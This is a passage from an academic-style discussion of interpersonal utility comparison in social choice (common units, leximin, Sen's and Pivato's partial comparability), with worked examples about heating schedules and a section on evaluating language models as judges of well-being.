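The common unit that Caradonna and Raines propose needs neither extended preferences nor human judges. Formally, it is a family of changes φₜ, each of which adds t units of some abstract good to a state x. Adding nothing leaves x as it was, and adding t units and then another t′ has the same effect as adding t + t′ at once. The good serves as a person's unit of utility if

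u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x and every feasible t. A person's preferences must meet two conditions for this. They must always prefer more of the good, and adding the same amount to two states must never change which one they prefer.

Money is the obvious example of a good that could meet these conditions for everyone. If 20 euros would exactly compensate Ana for having b instead of c, and 10 euros would exactly compensate Ben for having c instead of b, then Ana gains 20 units and Ben loses 10 in a move from b to c, so the sum rule selects c.

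Caradonna and Raines prove that two utility functions for the same preferences share a unit only if they differ by a constant. They also prove that the only transformations guaranteed to keep utilities comparable in their sense are αu + βᵢ, with one α for everybody and a separate βᵢ for each person. These transformations characterise cardinal unit comparability, so the result supports the sum rule but not leximin.

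In this theory, even incomes don't determine how people's utility levels compare. Suppose Ana and Ben each care only about their own income, and the options are 10 for Ana and 90 for Ben, or 40 for each. We can use an equal increase in both incomes as the common unit, so each person's utility is their income plus a constant. If the constants are equal, leximin picks the equal incomes, because the lowest level is 40 instead of 10. If we then add 100 to Ana's utilities, the levels become 110 and 90 for the unequal incomes, and 140 and 40 for the equal ones, so leximin picks the unequal incomes. The theory permits both sets of constants, so requiring equal incomes to mean equal levels would be a further assumption.

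There may also be more than one common unit. In the same example, multiplying both incomes by the same factor can serve as the unit, which makes each person's utility the logarithm of their income plus a constant. With the additive unit, the sum rule ranks the unequal incomes (10 and 90) above the equal ones (40 and 40), because their total is 100 rather than 80. With the logarithmic unit, it ranks the equal incomes higher, because 40 × 40 is greater than 10 × 90.

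If no change from some state would benefit everybody, no good can meet the conditions, and there is no common unit. This happens in the five-option example because every option is efficient, so a developer would have to bring in something else that both people want, such as money. Caradonna and Raines claim only that a planner can consistently treat the utilities as having a common unit, not that the utilities measure what people feel.

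In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use money to measure preferences between language model responses. They prove that no training method that uses only choices can always find the most preferred model. A choice records which response is better but not by how much, so correcting a dangerous medical error counts the same as improving the style. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The labellers reported that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer per item than choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56 per cent lower squared error than a model trained on choices alone.

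These payments measure differences between responses, so they contain no information about levels. The common unit is also questionable. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which is harmless for their purpose because they want to learn a single developer's preferences. If the labellers were different beneficiaries, this would be variance normalisation, and a person who cared more about everything would get no extra influence for it. Leaving the amounts as they are would give more influence to people who can afford to pay more.

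Whitfill and Slocum find that the rescaled amounts form a smooth distribution with a single peak, and take this as a sign that differences between labellers cause no problem overall. But the rescaling gives every labeller the same spread, so the shape of the distribution cannot show whether one labeller cared more than another.

### Ranking people by what they have

Another approach is to compare what people have instead of their utilities. Rawls's index of primary goods does this, and a system can often observe incomes or hours of heating more easily than welfare. But people want different things. Suppose Mira values an hour of heating twice as much as an hour of free time, and Tom has the opposite preference. An index that counts every hour equally gives Mira 10 for eight hours of heating and two of free time, and 11 for three hours of heating and eight of free time. If she is the worst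 off, leximin applied to the index gives her the second bundle, although she prefers the first.

*Universal Social Orderings* (Fleurbaey and Tadenuma, 2009) shows how leximin can respect such preferences without using utilities. One method, due to Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler, fixes a reference bundle of goods and finds the fraction of it that each person would like as much as what they have. The person with the smallest fraction is worst off. Another method fixes a set of prices and calculates the least each person would have to spend to be as satisfied as they are with what they have. Both methods need only people's ordinal preferences over bundles.

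Fleurbaey and Tadenuma's case for leximin is unusual because it starts from a mild requirement. If two people have the same preferences, and one has more of every good than the other, a transfer that narrows the gap in every good must not make things worse. They combine this with separability, respect for each person's own preferences, and two conditions on how to compare individuals. The comparison must be continuous, and it may depend only on each person's indifference curve, meaning the set of bundles they like exactly as much as their own. Among populations of equal size, leximin is the only rule that satisfies all five requirements.

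The mild requirement leads to such strong priority because it is stated in amounts of goods, not fractions of the reference bundle. Under this requirement, a transfer of equal amounts is acceptable even if it raises the poorer person's fraction only slightly and lowers the richer person's a great deal.

These axioms don't specify the reference bundle or the prices, and the choice can affect who is worst off. Suppose that each week Mira has six hours of heating and six of free time, and Tom has seven of each.

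| Method | Mira | Tom | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of 10 hours of heating and 10 of free time | 0.60 | 0.70 | Mira |
| Fraction of 5 hours of heating and 20 of free time | 0.60 | 0.47 | Tom |
| Least cost, if an hour of either costs 1 | 9 | 10.5 | Mira |
| Least cost, if heating costs 2 and free time 1 | 18 | 10.5 | Tom |

Tom has more of both goods, yet he counts as worse off under two of the four methods. A better choice of method cannot fully solve this problem, as four comparisons show:

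- Mira with 4 hours of heating and 9 of free time has more of both than Tom with 3 and 8.
- Tom prefers 3 and 8 to 9 and 3.
- Tom with 9 and 3 has more of both than Mira with 8 and 2.
- Mira prefers 8 and 2 to 4 and 9.

Suppose that having more of everything always made one person better off than another, and that people's own preferences always determined which of their own positions was better. Together, these principles would imply that Mira with 4 and 9 is better off than herself with the same 4 and 9, which is a contradiction. A ranking must therefore give up one of them. Ranking people by primary goods does not always respect their preferences, while ranking them by equivalent bundles sometimes places a person at the bottom who has more of everything than someone else.

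Equivalent bundles also leave out anything that doesn't affect people's indifference curves. If chronic pain makes a tenant miserable but leaves her preferences between heating and free time unchanged, she counts as being as well off as a healthy tenant with the same bundle. A designer can add health to the bundle, but only with information about how people would trade it against other goods. These methods provide levels, but they aren't meant to discover how people feel. They are best defended as fair treatment, since they determine which differences between people a public rule should take into account.

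### Language models as judges of well-being

A language model is trained on many comparisons between people's lives, so its data contain more relevant evidence than those of a reward model trained on choices. Given a description of Ana's and Ben's circumstances, it can produce a judgement about who seems worse off. This doesn't refute the sceptical argument, because the model's training data include human comparisons as well as choices. It does, however, raise the question of how good the model's judgements are.

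There is little direct evidence on this. Language models simulated the users in the MaxMin-RLHF and GLHF experiments, but they judged how well answers suited each user, not which user was worse off. Whitfill and Slocum's model predicted strengths of preference and was checked against the labellers' own statements. None of these experiments tested a comparison of levels between people.

Researchers could test this directly by describing two people in specific outcomes and asking a model and several human judges who is worse off. The benchmark would be how often the judges agree with each other. A high overall rate of agreement could still mislead. Suppose 80 out of 100 pairs are easy, and the model agrees with the judges on all of these and on half of the 20 hard ones. It agrees 90 per cent of the time but does no better than chance on the hard pairs. A system that serves people in broadly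 similar circumstances will mostly face hard pairs.

Testing whether a model can predict people's ratings of their own lives would be easier, but accurate predictions would not settle the comparison either. Even perfect predictions of Mira's and Tom's ratings would reflect how Tom uses the scale as well as how comfortable he is, so the controller could still protect the wrong tenant.

Agreement with human judges shows that a model can imitate them. It is evidence that the model's comparisons are correct only to the extent that we have independent reasons to trust the judges, such as their knowing both people well or having lived in both situations. If judges overlook people who rarely complain, a model trained on their judgements will probably do the same, and they will agree closely because they share the error. A useful test would therefore include cases where careful interviews later changed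 the judges' minds, and check whether the model's first answer matched the judges' first impression or their revised view.

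## Choosing when comparisons are only partly settled

Hardly anyone doubts that a person in agony is worse off than a person who is mildly bored. But even people who know Ana and Ben well may be unsure whether Ana in b is worse off than Ben in c. A designer often has some secure comparisons and many doubtful ones. These give more information than separate preferences but less than a common scale.

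### A set of scalings instead of one

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, argued that people often make judgements that need only partial comparability. If Nero enjoyed watching Rome burn, we don't need to know exactly how his units of utility convert into those of the other Romans to say that they lost more than he gained.

Sen's method replaces the single scaling of people's utilities with a set of admissible scalings. One outcome ranks above another only if its total is higher under every scaling in the set. In the five-option example, suppose we measure utilities in range units and multiply Ben's by a factor m. The sum rule can rank more pairs of options when m is allowed to vary less.

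| Possible values of m | What the sum rule settles |
|---|---|
| Any positive number | d and e tie |
| 0.75 to 1.25 | c is above all the others; d and e tie |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | c is above b, and b is above a, d and e; d and e tie |
| Exactly 1 | c, then b, then a, d and e tied |

The first row shows the ranking under the Pareto principle, which uses no comparisons between people, and the last shows the ranking under the ordinary sum rule. Sen's intermediate assumptions form a continuum between the two. The choice of c is already settled in the second row, although most of the ranking below c is still open.

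These scalings differ only in their units, because the zeros don't affect the sum rule's ranking. For leximin, the set of scalings must also cover the possible zeros. If the unit is fixed, the set is given by a range of values for the relative shift s.

| Possible values of s | What leximin settles | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0.1 | b is above c, and c is above a, d and e | a against d and e |
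| 0 to 0.3 | b and c are above a, d and e | b against c |

In the first row, leximin picks b throughout, because Ben in c is always worse off than Ana in b, and Ana in a is always worse off than Ben in b. In the second row, Ben's level in c ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 while Ana's in b is 0.6, so we cannot say which position is worse, and both b and c remain.

### Maximin and leximin without a complete ordering

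Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, starts from an ordering of personal states instead of a set of numbers. A personal state combines somebody's psychology with their circumstances, much like the positions in Sen's extended ordering. Pivato's ordering may leave many pairs of states unranked, but it must agree with each person's preferences about their own circumstances. Also, for any state of one person, every other person must have some state that is at least as good and some state that is at least as bad.

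In Pivato's model, the gaps in the ordering can be either underdetermined or indeterminate, in List's sense. In one of his examples, everyone has the same utility unit, and the distance between two people's zeros is unknown but has an upper limit that grows with the difference between their psychologies, so similar people are easier to compare than dissimilar ones.

Pivato's approximate maximin counts outcome y as at least as good as x if, for every person in y, somebody in x is no better off according to the ordering. The same person in x can meet this condition for several people in y. When s is between −0.2 and 0.1, Ben in c is no better off than either Ben or Ana in b, so b is at least as good as c. If s may be as high as 0.3, the ordering no longer ranks Ben in c against Ana in b, and b no longer counts as at least as good as c.

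A stricter test, the Suppes–Sen criterion, requires each person in y to be matched with a different person in x. Every ranking that satisfies Pivato's versions of anonymity and weak Pareto must agree with this criterion wherever it ranks two options, so leximin, OWAs and the sum rule all do. But it ranks very few pairs. For both ranges of s above, it ranks only d and e.

If the ordering meets mild regularity conditions, approximate maximin has an equivalent numerical definition. We consider every numerical scale that fits the ordering and rank y at least as high as x only if the lowest level in y is at least as high as the lowest level in x under all of these scales. This applies Sen's idea to levels. Replacing maximin with leximin here gives an incomplete leximin.

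Incomplete leximin can leave two options unranked when approximate maximin ranks them as equal. Suppose that Lena is equally badly off in b and c, and certainly worse off than Ana and Ben. Approximate maximin then ranks b and c as equal, because it compares only the lowest levels, which are Lena's in both. Incomplete leximin also compares Ana with Ben, and if s lies between 0 and 0.3, it leaves b and c unranked.

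### What Pivato's theorem requires

Pivato's theorem covers rules built in the same way from any complete ranking of utility lists that satisfies anonymity and weak Pareto. The rule applies this ranking under every scale that fits the ordering of states, and keeps only the unanimous verdicts. He adds two axioms:

- Minimal decisiveness: the rule ranks two outcomes whenever the ordering ranks all the positions in them against each other.
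- Minimal equity: there is a case in which the worst-off person gains, a better-off person loses without falling below them, everybody else is unaffected, and the rule counts the change as no worse.

If the possible states are varied enough, a minimally decisive rule must follow one fixed rank whenever the levels at that rank differ. Like the earlier single-rank theorem, this result excludes OWAs that weight more than one rank.

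According to the theorem, if the rule also satisfies minimal equity, approximate maximin agrees with all its verdicts. This is correct for two people, but for three or more the equity axiom, as Pivato states it, is too weak. Suppose that three people's levels change from 1, 1.5 and 5 to 2, 1.5 and 3. The worst-off person gains, the best-off person loses, and the median rises from 1.5 to 2. The axiom requires a rule to favour such a change in only one case, so a rule that ranks outcomes by their median satisfies it, although that rule often disagrees with maximin. Requiring the same verdict in every such case would exclude the median rule.

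In a later paper, *Aggregation of incomplete ordinal preferences with approximate interpersonal comparisons*, Pivato (2010) characterises the Suppes–Sen criterion and approximate versions of maximin and leximin, and lets people's preferences about their own lives be incomplete too. Pivato (2013), in *Social welfare with incomplete ordinal interpersonal comparisons*, gives axioms for maximin and leximin. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012) also start from incomplete individual preferences, and derive an incomplete ordering of personal situations that they use to judge distributions.

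Pivato claims that even very weak comparisons can narrow the choice considerably. For example, with exact comparability and s at 0, the best lottery over Ana's and Ben's options gives c a chance of about 71 per cent and a the rest. If s can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, the lotteries that remain are those that give c a chance between 64 and 79 per cent and a the rest. The choice among lotteries is fully settled only if s is exact, but the choice among the original five options is b for every s in this range.

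### Testing a choice across normalisations

A designer can apply the same idea to the recipes for normalising utilities:

1. List the normalisations that have a defensible claim to show who is worse off, and write down the reason for each.
2. Apply leximin under each of them separately.
3. Discard an option if some other option is better under every normalisation on the list.
4. If one option is left, choose it. Otherwise report the remaining options as unsettled, together with the comparison that would decide between them.

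For Ana and Ben, the list might contain range normalisation, which sets s at 0, and variance normalisation with zeros at the means, which sets s at 0.3. It would leave out measuring utility from option a as the status quo, because that measures people's gains rather than how well off they are. Leximin picks b under the first normalisation and c under the second, and both options rank above a, d and e under each normalisation. In the report, a, d and e would be ruled out, and the choice between b and c would depend on whether Ana in b is worse off than Ben in c. A designer can ask people who know them both.

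The result depends heavily on the list. If every zero is admissible, every Pareto-efficient option survives, so the test adds nothing to Pareto efficiency. If the list contains only one recipe, the choice looks settled only because nobody has considered an alternative.

Testing only the extreme cases can also mislead. In the earlier example of stretching Ben's scale, c came first under an OWA with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 at m = 0.6 and at m = 1.8, but b came first at m = 1. But for leximin with two people and a fixed unit, testing the two ends of the range of s is enough, because raising s can reverse the ranking of two options only once.

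*Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation* distinguishes necessary winners, which come first in every case, from possible winners, which come first in at least one. Keeping only the possible winners would be a mistake here. Suppose the only admissible values of s were −0.6 and 0.3. Leximin would rank a first at −0.6 and c first at 0.3, with b second at both. No option beats b under both normalisations, so the third step keeps b even though it is not a possible winner.

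The order of the steps matters too. In the next table, two judges assign levels to three tenants under heating schedules x and y.

| Schedule and judge | Mira | Tom | Lena | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, first judge | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| x, second judge | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| y, both judges | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Both judges rank y higher because each thinks somebody in x is worse off than everybody in y, though they disagree about who. If we first keep only the comparisons on which the judges agree, nobody in x is worse off than Lena in y according to both, so leximin leaves the schedules unranked. We can therefore rank more schedules by applying leximin to each judge's levels first and then keeping the rankings they share.

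Majority comparisons would settle even more, but Pivato warns that they can form cycles, as the majority votes on A, B and C did earlier. Leximin may then have no lowest position to start from.

An unsettled pair is also different from a tie. Let b′ give Ana 0.55 and Ben 0.45, so that both like it less than b. With s between 0 and 0.3, leximin leaves b′ and c unsettled, just as it does b and c. A program that treated unsettled options as equal could switch from b to c and then from c to b′, leaving both people worse off than at the start. It can avoid this by keeping a record of the options it has given up and never switching to an option that is clearly worse than any of them.

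### Ways to finish an unsettled choice

The heating has to be set to something, so a designer may need a way to choose between b and c. The table compares several methods, using the normalisations s = 0 and s = 0.3.

| Way to finish | Choice | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| OWA with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | c | Ana's gain with Ben's loss |
| Least regret, both normalisations in range units | Tie | Losses under different normalisations |
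| Least regret, z-scores left as they are | c | The same, with a different unit |
| Average with 60% credence in s = 0, in range units | b | Losses under different normalisations, weighted by credence |
| The same average, z-scores left as they are | c | The same, with a different unit |
| Public decision about the scale | b or c | People's claims to fair treatment |

The flatter OWA picks c under both normalisations, but it relies on a common unit, which leximin did not need. If Ben's unit might be more than a third larger than assumed, its choice could depend on the zeros again. Someone who adopts flatter weights only to reach a decision has changed the moral rule to make up for missing facts.

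The least-regret rule keeps the priority for the worst off and chooses the option whose largest regret across the normalisations is smallest. An option's regret under a normalisation is the highest minimum utility that any available option achieves, minus that option's own minimum. In range units, b has regrets of 0 and 0.1, and c has regrets of 0.1 and 0, so they tie. If we leave the second normalisation in z-scores, b's regret under it becomes 0.27, and c wins. Dividing everyone's utilities by the same standard deviation cannot change who is worst off, but here it increases the regrets under that normalisation.

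Lu and Boutilier, in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, use the same criterion when only part of each voter's preferences is known. They measure regret using the voting rule's own score. If the rule awards points, regret is measured in points whatever the missing preferences turn out to be. Leximin has no such score, so a designer has to supply one.

Averaging runs into the same difficulty. With 60 per cent credence in s = 0, the average lowest level in range units is 0.54 for b and 0.52 for c, but c comes out ahead if the second normalisation uses z-scores. The result also depends on what is averaged. At 40 per cent credence in s = 0, averaging the lowest levels favours c, by 0.58 to 0.56, but averaging each person's level first gives s = 0.18, and leximin then picks b. The first method uses the level of whoever is worst off under each normalisation,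 and the second uses the level of whoever is worst off on average.

Averaging may even produce a rule other than leximin. Pivato (2013), in *Risky social choice with incomplete or noisy interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, treats the unknown comparisons as random and assumes that the planner's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. These assumptions lead to a utilitarian rule, which doesn't depend on s when the unit is fixed.

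A designer who wants to avoid measuring losses can follow the more probable comparison. If Ben in c is more likely than not to be worse off than Ana in b, the system picks b. This needs only the probability of one comparison of levels, so it is closest to what leximin already uses. But it ignores the size of the possible losses, and with three or more options the most probable verdicts can form a cycle.

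The remaining option is to choose a scale publicly. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe a preparatory stage at which someone selects comparable utility functions before any rule applies, and they accept that the theory can hardly resolve disagreements about this selection. The purpose of choosing a scale publicly is to treat people fairly rather than to find the correct one, and people can challenge the reasons for the choice.

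If Ana and Ben choose the scale after seeing the options, Ana benefits from any s between 0.2 and 0.3 and Ben from any lower value, so a vote on the scale would just be a vote between b and c. If they agree on the scale before they know the options, and keep it for many decisions, neither can choose it to get their preferred option in this one. They would still need a way to reopen the agreement if, for example, Ben developed a chronic illness that the scale did not reflect.
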